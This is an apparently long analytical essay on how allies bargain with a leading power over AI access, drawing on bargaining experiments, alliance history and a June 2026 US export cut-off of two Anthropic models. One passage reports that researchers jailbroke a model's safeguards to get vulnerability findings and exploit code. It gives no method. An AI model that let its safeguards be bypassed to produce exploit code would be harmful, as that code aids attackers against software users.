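A player with θ = 0 cares only about tokens, while one with θ = 1 cares only about getting a larger share than the other player, so nine tokens against zero is a perfect result. In the model, players can also make mistakes, but they do so less often when the better choice is more obvious. Bargainers split the gains from agreement in the standard way, and what each expects to get if bargaining fails includes the risk of an explosion.

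Under the formula, a threat of mutual harm is most believable when the person making it is doing badly and their partner is doing well. Suppose that failure would give A 60 tokens and B only 30. B then prefers the button if θ is above about 0.52. If the payments are reversed, θ has to be above about 0.82, because B has more to lose and A has less.

People mostly behaved as this predicts. They pressed the button more often when A's fallback was high and B's was low. But 85% of B players never pressed it, and it went unpressed in more than 97% of encounters. Both A and B players expected it to be pressed more often than it was.

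This exaggerated fear did win concessions. When the two sides reached a deal, B's share was larger on average than in the baseline. In the version with a visible warning, A's offers rose by about eight tokens after B activated the button. Yet B earned no more overall. A few explosions wiped out many small gains, and the threat also led to bad deals, with pairs agreeing more often to divide 100 tokens in rounds where each side would have received 60 without a deal. Useful agreements did not become more common. Total earnings fell by more than 3%, and A bore most of the loss.

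An ally should be careful about reading too much into this result. The players were amateurs, and 26% of those who explained why they had used the button said they were curious, which is not why governments cut off trade. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so carrying out a threat once might make the next one more effective. The experiment excluded that benefit by design. Still, the result is a useful warning against counting only the concessions that threats have won and leaving out the threats that failed.

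### When bluffing pays

So far we have assumed that each side knows what the other's alternatives are worth. When the leader has to guess, an ally has a reason to exaggerate, as Fearon pointed out. Suppose some allies have an alternative worth 60, while others have one worth 40 but may claim it is worth 60. If an ally leaves, the leader is left with 30.

If the leader believes the claim and meets the ally's demand, it keeps 40. If it calls the claim by insisting on 50–50, it keeps 50 when the ally is bluffing and 30 when the ally is honest and leaves. It should therefore call if it thinks more than half of such claims are bluffs. If a departure would leave it with only 10, it should call only if it thinks more than three quarters are bluffs. The more a departure would hurt the leader, the surer it must be that the ally is bluffing before it calls.

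The ally gains 10 if its bluff works. If the leader calls the bluff, the ally is back at 50 and has damaged its credibility, which might make it lose 10 in later talks. Bluffing is then worthwhile as long as the leader calls fewer than half of all claims. If a failed bluff loses the ally 40, bluffing is worthwhile only if the leader calls fewer than one in five. An ally that expects to negotiate with Washington for decades should bluff less than one that needs a single agreement.

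An ally's decision to bluff and the leader's decision to call depend on each other. If one ally in five has the good alternative and all the others bluff, four claims in five are false. The leader would then call every time, so nobody would bluff. But if nobody bluffed, the leader would believe every claim, and bluffing would become worthwhile again. The stable outcome lies in between. If a failed bluff sets an ally back by 10, weak allies bluff one time in four, which makes half of all claims true, and the leader calls half of all claims. In one case in ten overall, an ally with a genuine alternative leaves because the leader took it for a bluffer. If at least half of all allies had the good alternative, the leader would grant every request.

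Strong and weak allies can threaten to leave equally easily, so words alone can't separate them, but spending can. Suppose an ally must move its data and retrain its staff before it can leave, and leaving is worth 65 once that work is done. The work costs the strong ally 5 and the weak one 25, which is why their alternatives were worth 60 and 40 to begin with. Money already spent no longer affects the decision to leave, so the leader would have to offer 65 to either ally after it had prepared. After paying for the preparation, the strong ally would be left with 60, which is better than 50, and the weak ally with 40, which is worse. Only the strong ally prepares, so the leader can take preparation as proof that an ally is strong.

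A memorandum of understanding with another supplier proves much less, since any government can sign one. A weak ally that spent the 25 would have a credible threat, but the threat would be worth less than the 25. Schelling's house buyer has the same problem if he moves his business to another part of town to make the house worth less to him.

Preparation makes leaving more attractive, whereas a public commitment makes giving in more damaging. Suppose the weak ally's prime minister promises on television never to accept less than 60. If breaking the promise would do political damage worth 5, accepting 50 would still be worth 45 to the government, more than the 40 from leaving, so its threat to leave is a bluff. If the damage would be 15, accepting 50 would be worth only 35, so the government would rather leave and the threat is real. Muthoo states the general rule that a bargainer's power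 increases with how much it would lose by going back on its commitment.

Such a promise is also some evidence that a government has a good alternative, because a government without one would risk either a humiliating retreat or a departure that hurts its country. The leader still has to judge how much breaking the promise would hurt the government, and foreigners often misjudge that.

An ally can also show that it has a good alternative by waiting. Muthoo describes strikes and other damaging delays as ways for one side to show what it knows, because someone with a poor alternative will usually settle sooner. An ally's claim to have a good alternative therefore becomes more believable as it keeps negotiating through months of restricted access, whereas signing within a week suggests to the leader that the alternative was weak.

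### A test for any threat

Four questions are enough to judge a particular threat.

1. **Is the ally better off carrying it out than giving in?** Compare the two positions after the leader has refused, counting every cost to the ally. If carrying it out is better, the threat is credible. How the ally would have fared under a generous offer is irrelevant at that point.
2. **If not, has the ally bound itself?** A law, a public promise or reputation with other governments counts only for as much as the ally would lose by abandoning it. If nothing makes giving in the worse choice, the threat is a bluff.
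3. **Would the leader lose more than the concession costs?** Count any similar concessions to other allies.
4. **What can the leader see?** If it can't recognise a real threat, it may refuse and suffer the consequences. If it can't recognise a bluff, it may pay. Spending that only a serious ally would undertake is better evidence than a speech.

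## What weaker allies have won by threatening to leave

Military alliances resemble bargaining between an ally and the AI leader more closely than laboratory experiments do. Dozens of states have relied on American protection since the Second World War, and some have tried to get better terms by threatening to do without it.

### Reassurance as a concession

American leaders repeatedly promise to stand by their allies, even though a patron (a state that protects others) would seem to gain from keeping its allies nervous, so that they spend more on their own defence. In *Promises under Pressure*, Blankenship (2018) argues that leaders make these promises to stop allies from leaving.

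An ally can leave by arming itself, coming to terms with the enemy, finding another protector or just becoming less willing to host bases and join sanctions. Leaving rarely means cancelling the treaty. The threat to leave is credible if the ally could defend itself or get protection elsewhere, and it worries the patron if the ally has something the patron needs. A shared enemy can strengthen either side's bargaining position, because it makes the patron keener to keep its allies and the allies more afraid to go.

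In Blankenship's model, the outcome depends on how much better American protection is than the ally's best alternative. Suppose an ally sees a 40% chance that the United States would abandon it in a war, or 10% if Washington has reassured it. The ally would lose 20 if it were abandoned while unprepared, and rearming costs 7. If protection is worth 20 more than the alternative, an ally without reassurance can expect 4 from carrying on as before (60% of 20, minus 40% of 20), 5 from rearming (60% of 20, minus 7) and 0 from leaving. It therefore rearms, without the United States having promised anything.

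Now suppose the ally has a better alternative, so that protection is worth only 10 more than that alternative. Without reassurance, carrying on is worth −2, rearming −1 and leaving 0, so the ally leaves. With reassurance, carrying on is worth 7. The United States therefore reassures this ally and accepts its small army.

To test the theory, Blankenship counted how often American presidents publicly reaffirmed their commitment to each ally between 1950 and 2010, and added visits by presidents and secretaries of state. The data cover more than 1,300 combinations of ally and year, excluding the Americas. Blankenship measured an ally's ability to leave by the size of its economy, whether it had a nuclear reactor, and how many alliances it had without the United States.

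The estimates imply that an ally with twice the GDP received about 26% more statements and visits. Allies with a nuclear reactor, a first step towards a bomb, received about 56% more. Having other alliances seemed to help too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Presidents who oversaw the end of long wars gave about 25% more reassurance, at times when allies had good reason to doubt that the United States would stay committed.

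GDP is an awkward measure of an ally's ability to leave, because presidents have other reasons to visit large economies. Blankenship controlled for income per head and found that larger allies also hosted more American troops, but size could still reflect an ally's importance rather than its independence. Statements and visits also require little of a patron, which might give them freely but refuse to share something scarce, such as computing power.

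Military spending is a harder test because it shows which allies could resist American demands for money. During the Cold War, the allies most exposed to attack spent about 92% more than the least exposed, after allowing for the size of their economies and other differences. Allies next to important sea passages, such as Turkey and Denmark, spent about 24% less than others. Both differences are smaller and less certain when the data include later years.

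The allies beside sea passages did not receive more promises, however. Blankenship suggests they already knew the United States needed them too much to abandon them. If the same is true of allies with a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, their position may protect them from American demands but win them little that is new.

### Allies that could be pushed and allies that could not

West Germany was both strong and exposed, so the United States combined promises with demands for payment. American officials threatened to withdraw troops unless West Germany bought American weapons to offset the cost of keeping them there, and promised that at least six divisions would stay if it did. According to *Protection's Price* (Blankenship 2020), agreements from 1961 to 1967 brought in about $1 billion each. South Korea was weaker and just as exposed. Its defence budget rose from $0.5 billion in 1965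 to nearly $2 billion in 1975, while the United States withdrew one of its divisions from the country.

The sea separated Japan from its enemies. Its defence budget grew quickly but remained below 1% of GDP. The Nixon administration asked only for moderate increases because it feared that Japan would rearm and become neutral if pressured.

France was even safer, with West Germany between it and the Soviet bloc. President Kennedy thought there was "not much we can do about France". Blankenship (2024) recounts in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing* that France left NATO's military command in the 1960s and put pressure on the dollar by exchanging its dollar reserves for gold.

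Britain is the closest precedent for a declining ally. In the 1960s the United States relied on British bases around the world and could not talk Britain out of withdrawing from Asia and the Middle East. But as Britain grew weaker, it became less valuable to Washington. A declining ally's threat to leave may therefore lose force even if leaving gets no harder.

### When the leader can look elsewhere

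The patron can threaten to leave too. Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019), in *The Shadow of Exit from NATO*, point out that the alliance faced the possibility of an American departure long before Donald Trump became president. Fang and Ramsay (2010), in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*, study a milder form of this threat, in which the patron stays in the alliance but looks for another partner for a particular operation.

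In their model, one country, the initiator, wants to start an operation that would bring a benefit of 1 each to itself and its ally. The operation costs between 1 and 1.5, so neither would pay for it alone. The ally offers a contribution, r. The initiator can accept it, or pay a search cost, c, to find out what an outsider would contribute, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There are two rounds, so the ally may get a chance to improve its offer.

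With r already on the table, a search improves the initiator's best offer by (1 − r)² / 2 on average. The initiator searches only if this is more than c, so the ally can prevent a search by offering

r* = 1 − √(2c).

The ally has to offer 0.4 if a search costs 0.18, and 0.6 if it costs 0.08. When searching is very expensive, the ally offers just enough to make the operation worthwhile for the initiator and keeps the whole gain.

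When the search cost c is low enough, the ally stops trying to prevent a search. It can instead offer 0.5 and hope the initiator finds nothing better. This works half the time and leaves the ally with 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.25. When c is below 1/32, preventing a search would take an offer above 0.75, which would leave the ally with less than 0.25, so it does better by taking the chance. With almost no cost of delay, its first offer drops from 0.75 to about 0.6 at that point. The initiator then searches and sometimes leaves with the outsider.

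Fang and Ramsay explain NATO's history by how hard it was for the United States to find other partners. In the early Cold War, most useful partners already belonged to one of two hostile blocs, so finding new ones was hard and the allies contributed little. In the 1970s relations with the Soviet Union and China improved, the United States could look elsewhere more easily, and the other NATO members spent more. When tensions rose around 1980, partners became harder to find again and the allies contributed less. By their account, finding partners should have become so easy after the Cold War that allies would contribute less and the United States would turn to temporary coalitions, as it did in Iraq in 2003. Between 1990 and 1998, the other members' defence spending fell by 31.4% as a share of GDP.

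Fang and Ramsay were explaining events that had already happened, and the fall in allied spending in the 1990s has a simpler explanation, which is that the Soviet Union had gone. They reply that a lower threat should also have reduced allied spending in the 1970s, when it rose. Blankenship attributes that rise to allies' fear of being left alone, as Congress was pressing for troops to come home after Vietnam. A few shifts within one alliance are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

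In both accounts, the leader's alternatives matter as well as the ally's. When France and Germany refused to join the invasion of Iraq, the United States found support in Poland and the Baltic states. An ally has little leverage if several others can offer the leader the same things, however good its own alternatives are.

### Iceland and the Cod Wars

Iceland is probably the most famous example of a small ally getting its way. It joined NATO in 1949 without an army, and from 1951 it hosted American forces at Keflavik, where aircraft tracked Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic. Iceland's economy depended on fish, and between 1958 and 1975 it extended its fishing limits from four nautical miles to 12, then 50 and finally 200, and demanded that British trawlers stay out. Britain sent warships to protect the trawlers.

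Iceland's coastguard could cut British trawlers' nets but could not defeat the Royal Navy, so Icelandic politicians warned that Iceland might close the base at Keflavik or leave NATO. Both mattered far more to the alliance than fishing rights. In February 1976 Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. Other NATO members wanted the dispute over, and in June Britain largely gave in. The settlement let it keep an average of 24 trawlers a day inside Iceland's 200-mile limit for six months, with no guaranteed access after that.

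Carrying out the threat would have left an unarmed country without American protection or the income from the base. Many Icelanders opposed that, and in 1974 more than 55,000 people, about a quarter of the population, had signed a petition to keep the American forces. The threat may well have been a bluff, but ignoring it was risky. Britain would lose several thousand jobs in and around its fishing ports if it settled, but if Iceland carried out the threat, NATO could lose its best position for watching Soviet submarines. Iceland had also shown that it would deal with Moscow. When British trawler owners shut its fish out of their ports in the 1950s, it sold fish to the Soviet Union.

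The law was also moving in Iceland's favour. The United States passed its own 200-mile fishing law in April 1976, and Britain claimed a 200-mile zone from January 1977. Iceland's threat probably brought the concession forward, but Britain might have had to make it within a few years anyway.

### The Philippines and the Visiting Forces Agreement

The Visiting Forces Agreement sets the legal terms on which American troops operate in the Philippines. In January 2020 Senator Ronald dela Rosa said that the United States had cancelled his visa. As police chief, dela Rosa had led President Rodrigo Duterte's violent campaign against drugs. Duterte threatened to end the agreement unless Washington reversed the decision within a month. In February the Philippines gave formal notice that it would end the agreement in 180 days. President Trump replied that he didn't mind and that the United States would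 save money.

Losing the Visiting Forces Agreement would have hurt the Philippines. China's navy was far stronger than its own, and Philippine forces relied on American training and help against Islamist militants. The country had also seen what could happen after an American withdrawal. In 1991 its Senate rejected a treaty that would have let the United States keep its naval base at Subic Bay, and American forces left in 1992. By early 1995 China had occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. Manila signed the agreement in 1998.

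Duterte's government suspended the countdown in June 2020 and extended the suspension twice. In December Duterte told the United States to supply at least 20 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine or leave. He withdrew the notice in July 2021, after meeting the American defence secretary. By early August about six million donated American doses had arrived, and Duterte described the outcome as give and take. But the United States was also donating vaccines to dozens of countries that had made no threats. The threat may have brought some doses sooner, but it is hard to point to a large concession that it produced.

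Suspending the threat helped Duterte avoid both an open retreat and a break that would have hurt the Philippines. But each time he extended the suspension, Washington had more reason to think the break would never come.

### New Zealand and ANZUS

New Zealand lost the American promise to defend it by going through with a policy that Washington opposed. The Labour government elected in 1984 wanted to stay in ANZUS, the alliance with Australia and the United States, but keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of its ports. The United States had a policy of not saying which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so it could not accept the ban without changing that policy. In February 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan. Washington cancelled joint exercises and reduced intelligence sharing, and in August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand.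 New Zealand made its nuclear-free policy law the next year.

New Zealand could risk this because nobody was likely to attack it. On Blankenship's index of geographic vulnerability, which runs from 0 to 2, it scores 0, along with Liberia. Its remoteness made the threat credible but also meant that the United States lost little by letting it go. A concession could have hurt the United States more, because other allies had large anti-nuclear movements and American officials feared that those allies would ask for the same exemption.

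Leva's *The Weaker Voice in Asymmetric Alliances* puts more weight on how the stronger ally responds to complaints. Weaker allies tend to leave if it gives them too little autonomy, and to stay if their objections change its behaviour. Leva compares New Zealand with Australia, which strengthened its ties with the United States in the same years. Washington was more flexible with Australia. In February 1985, the month of the Buchanan dispute, it let the Australian government go back on an agreement to help monitor tests of the MX missile.

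But Australia also hosted satellite ground stations, such as Pine Gap, that the United States would have struggled to replace. Australia was also asking for less, since the missile tests could go ahead without it. American flexibility may therefore have depended on what each ally could withhold and what the United States would give up with each concession. Leva treats the break as New Zealand's exit, although New Zealand never formally withdrew from the treaty. It wanted to keep the alliance on different terms, which the United States decided were not worth accepting.

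### The threats that nobody had to make

The selection problem in research on nuclear threats affects these three disputes too. A government that expects a threat to end in humiliation may keep quiet, so the threats that become public could be the ones most likely to succeed. The opposite bias is also plausible. If an ally could obviously leave, its patron has reason to satisfy it before it makes any threat, and the allies that threaten publicly are those whose quieter requests have failed. Duterte's ultimatum looks more like the second case.

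Suppose 20 allies want something from their patron. Ten could leave so easily that the patron gives them what they want without a quarrel. Six others publicly threaten to leave, and two of them get what they want. The remaining four make no threats and get nothing. A historian who studied only public threats would find a success rate of one in three, although the ability to leave, real or suspected, had won concessions for 12 of the 20.

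Blankenship measured allies' capacity to leave instead of their attempts because allies often look for alternatives when they feel neglected, so a simple comparison could make threats appear to cause neglect. Measuring capacity avoids much of this problem, though it can't show whether a particular promise would have come anyway. The case studies help here because American documents record officials worrying that West Germany or Japan would drift away.

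The patron also chooses which disputes to have with its allies. Blankenship (2023) notes in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* that the United States has sometimes not pressed allies to do more. An ally that was never asked has also won something, but its gain won't appear in a count of threats or refusals.

### What a technology dispute lacks

Iceland, the Philippines and New Zealand all threatened to restrict access to their own territory. A government can close a base or port on its own and reopen it later, usually without any large domestic company losing its main customer. If it stopped exports instead, companies would lose sales immediately and might not get their customers back.

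Iceland's location also gave it a lasting advantage, because the United States could not move the route that Soviet submarines took into the Atlantic. American companies, by contrast, can look for new suppliers or redesign a product, though how long that takes varies greatly by input.

Iceland had a further advantage that an ally seeking access to American AI would lack. The United States had the most to lose at Keflavik, but Britain was the one that had to give up fishing rights, so Washington could favour a settlement that required almost no sacrifice from it. In a dispute over AI, the United States would have to make the concession itself.

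An ally's concession on AI would also be harder to keep than Iceland's was. Once British trawlers had left, Iceland only needed them to stay away. An ally that wins access to a frontier model needs the American developer to keep the service running and to include the ally when the next model comes out.

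## The June 2026 cut-off of American AI models

In June 2026 the United States cut its allies off from two frontier models for about 18 days. This is the closest thing so far to a test of the allies' bargaining power, because their governments had to decide at short notice whether to plead, threaten or wait.

Anthropic released both models on June 9 as versions of the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

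### The order and its reversal

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the directive came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

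The government was worried about a jailbreak, which is a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model.

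Officials took the report more seriously. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made pre-release testing voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system.

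The government reversed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Foreigners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out with the government which international partners could have it.

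### What the allies asked for

The European Union had just spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, protested on June 14. Its complaint was about unequal treatment, according to the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

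The British prime minister's office spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reports that Washington rejected the request. An American official quoted in the *New York Post* called exempting another country "completely illogical" because the order was meant to protect American technology, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

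Britain had a better claim to an exemption than most countries because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. This may have earned some goodwill at Anthropic, but the company could not grant the exemption, and the officials who could did not need the institute's help that week.

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from June 15 to 17. At the opening dinner, delegates spoke to Lutnick about letting a small number of "trusted partners" use the models despite the ban. Diplomats said the partners might be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). The summit produced no such scheme. Its closing statement promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*).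 On the last day, the leaders had lunch with Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the lunch ended without binding commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

The government lifted the controls before NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on July 7 and 8, so allies never had to decide whether to bring up the cut-off at a summit about their own defence.

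### Whether anyone made a costly threat

Most allied leaders appealed to shared interests or talked about depending less on the United States in future. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said Europe and America used each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so both would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada was already pursuing this policy, and Carney did not make it conditional on anything Washington did.

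The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made the clearest public threat on June 17, when he said "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could simply turn them off overnight. A boycott would hurt both sides, since American developers would lose customers and French users would have to make do with weaker models.

Macron's threat was not very convincing, because on the same day he was looking for ways to get Europeans access to the best American models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The condition he named still held after the models returned, since the Commerce Department could pull access again whenever it saw fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Yet on July 1 the Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos.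 The Commission doesn't speak for French buyers, but its eagerness suggests that Europe as a whole was not about to stop buying.

Neither DW nor Rose and colleagues mention any government threatening to stop exports of chipmaking equipment or to retaliate through trade. Ministers could have made such threats in private, and Lutnick would have had little reason to publicise them.

Even a government with a credible threat had reasons not to use it in June. Officials were already saying that the lock-down might last only a few weeks, so an export stop would have had little time to do damage before the models came back. The immediate loss was also small. The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been out for three days, and they could go back to the one they had used the week before. The allies'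 restraint in June is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they lost all American frontier models for a year.

### Joining Pax Silica without a guarantee

The EU's only leverage that month, short of stopping exports, was its signature on Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The United States wanted the signature because it needs European support to reduce its dependence on China for critical minerals. But France's objections to joining held up the whole EU.

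According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips, including those on machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. The EU then joined in late June, while the order against Anthropic's models was still in force.

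Roberto Viola, the EU official who went to Washington to sign, also wanted a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models. This was his first priority, but according to Reiners, he did not get even an informal promise.

Reiners thinks Washington refused because it wants allies to commit to American technology while it stays free to use their dependence when convenient. This interpretation fits the official position that an exemption from the June order would make no sense. But the two requests also differed in ways that would have mattered even to an administration without that motive.

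The first difference is timing. France asked for its assurance while it was still blocking the EU's entry, so the United States had to satisfy France or go without the EU. Viola asked on a trip whose purpose was to sign. He could have left without signing if the Americans refused, but that would have embarrassed the Commission and reopened a matter it had just settled with France. The Americans had good reason to expect he would sign anyway, and he did.

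The French assurance also demanded much less of the United States, which only had to refrain from adding a condition to membership and could still press the Dutch government directly about ASML's exports. To guarantee Europe uninterrupted access, officials would have had to contradict what they were doing at the time and limit what the government could do the next time it feared that a model was dangerous. Pax Silica's other members would probably have wanted the same guarantee, and so would Britain, which had just heard that it had no chance of an exemption.

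France's success is modest evidence that an ally can avoid a new obligation by refusing to join until the leader drops it. It is impossible to know whether France would have kept the EU out for much longer, and the reliability of an informal assurance depends on the administration that gave it.

### Why access came back

Several events between June 12 and June 30 might explain the reversal. Anthropic changed the model's safeguards, negotiated with the government, and was losing sales because of the shutdown. Allies also complained.

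The official explanation is that the government and Anthropic fixed the flaw together. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Lutnick then wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

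The timing fits, but the repair cannot have made the world much safer if other models could already do the same things. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* calls this an oddity of the decision to impose the controls. The classifier also does not explain the first easing, on June 26, when the government released Mythos 5, which had the weaker safeguards, to a list of American organisations. The government seems to have been satisfied by knowing who the users were.

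**Company lobbying.** Anthropic met Commerce Department officials in Washington on the Monday after the order, and the negotiations lasted two weeks. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the curbs took the best tools away from people defending against cyberattacks. Export lawyers doubted that the department had the power to restrict a model that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy.

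In return, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models for testing before release, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing power. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but the company presented it as an expansion. The administration had failed to persuade Amodei to hold back Fable 5 before the order, but it gained a better chance of being consulted next time. A bargain between the two is therefore a plausible explanation, and repairing the flaw would have been part of it.

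DW put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion in 18 days. The shutdown can have cost Anthropic only a fraction of that, since customers could still use the older models. The larger worry was the company's planned stock-market listing, which bankers expected to raise $30 billion to $60 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

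Investors do not seem to have panicked. A week into the shutdown, a prediction market still gave an 85% chance that Anthropic would announce a listing before November, about the same as before it began. Jay Ritter, who studies such listings at the University of Florida, thought the market expected the curbs to end soon. The financial pressure was on Anthropic, so it explains the company's willingness to make promises better than it explains the government's decision. The administration cared about the industry in general, and an official had said on the first day that Trump did not want to hurt it.

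The order in which access returned suggests that allied pressure did not bring about the reversal. If it had, one would expect allies to have got something before everyone else, or at least at the same time. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and the allies' requests for special treatment failed. The government later lifted the controls for the whole world, so no ally was rewarded for complaining. Officials had said during the British lobbying that any retreat would probably be worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

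The known facts make sense without allied pressure, but they would be hard to explain without the talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. June 2026 is therefore a very weak precedent for successful bargaining by allies. The complaints may still have had some effect, since Lutnick heard them in person at Évian, and an administration already looking for a way out may have been glad to end an argument with seven or eight governments.

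### Was it coercion?

European politicians soon called the American government's power over the models a "kill switch". Reiners thinks this misreads what happened. In his view, the administration reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool it had, export controls. If it wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

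The record supports him on the main point. Coercion requires a demand, and the United States did not ask its allies for anything in exchange for the models, so Britain could not have regained access by making a concession. The shutdown also affected American users from the first day, which made it poorly suited to putting pressure on Britain or the EU. The controls stayed in place for several days after the EU signed Pax Silica, and there is no sign that they were lifted in exchange for its signature.

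Reiners's argument about cost is less reassuring. The June order hurt Americans so much because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners quickly enough. By June 26 it was supplying Mythos 5 only to an approved list of American organisations. Screening the hundreds of millions of users of a public model would be much harder, but it is a technical problem, and a company that has lost its best product for 18 days has every reason to work on it. If developers solve it, a government could cut off a single country without interrupting service to Americans. The leader would then lose only that country's business, which would make a threat to cut it off more credible.

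The risk of an interruption matters more to a buyer than whether it comes from malice or from a panic about a jailbreak. Suppose that an American model is worth 60 a year to a health ministry, the best alternative is worth 50, and the ministry would lose 40 if access were interrupted. The American model is the better choice as long as the chance of an interruption in any year is below 25%. Before June, most ministries would have put that chance close to zero. A ministry that now puts it at 10% will still choose the American model, but the model's advantage over the alternative has shrunk from 10 to 6.

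The allies' alternatives therefore became more attractive relative to American models in June, although they had not improved. That could give an ally more bargaining power if its alternative was already nearly good enough. Most allies' alternatives were not, and having the best model with a 10% risk of losing it for a few weeks is still better than never having it.

Reiners concludes that Washington should offer the guarantee it refused to Viola, because fear of being cut off encourages Europeans to look elsewhere and the guarantee would calm them. American officials accept this logic in some cases. In 2025 they loosened controls on Nvidia chips for China partly because they feared that China would otherwise buy from Huawei. But Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, complained that the office that stopped Fable was letting advanced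 chips go to China "in exchange for a cut of the take", and he called the whole approach ad hoc and transactional. An ally trying to predict how Washington would respond to a threat has to allow for many decisions of this kind.

### Access since July

When Fable 5 returned, foreigners could buy it again on the same terms as Americans, but they gained no right to it, and the Commerce Department kept its power to stop them. Anthropic and the government together decided who could have access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier planned to extend Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and it resumed this work in July. The Commission was among those still asking for access. It already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which gave it a second supplier, but one subject to the same government.

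The EU and the United States also began planning a regular technology dialogue to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman said that the EU's own legislation was "not up for negotiation", which rules out one concession Washington might have wanted in return for a guarantee. According to Reiners, there was still no guarantee by mid-October, and the United States had tightened its controls on frontier models since the G7 summit.

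The government has also limited access less visibly, by asking a company to delay a launch. On the day the government partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would start with a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's promise of early access for government testers makes such requests easier. An ally that loses a model it is already using will notice at once and may protest, as Britain did. If the model instead arrives later in Europe, or goes first to 100 American companies, the ally has lost no existing service that it could ask to have restored, and it has no particular day on which to object.

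Since November, developers' own caution has become a further obstacle. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The government did not order the pause, which also applies to Americans. The pause does not by itself prevent Anthropic from giving a new model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos in April, and being selected becomes more valuable the longer the pause lasts.

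A promise from Washington would not be enough to secure that place. The US government can promise not to block exports to Europe, but Anthropic could still withhold a model it considers too dangerous to release. An ally that wants dependable access at the end of 2026 needs commitments from both the government and the developer, and so far it has neither.

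## Withholding chipmaking machines, memory and materials

During the June cut-off, no allied government publicly threatened to hold back supplies from the American AI industry, although at least three could seriously harm it by doing so. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the memory in AI chips, and Japanese companies make chemicals and equipment that every advanced chip factory needs. All three are chokepoints, parts of a supply chain that others depend on and cannot soon replace or avoid.

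### How an export stop would reach the United States

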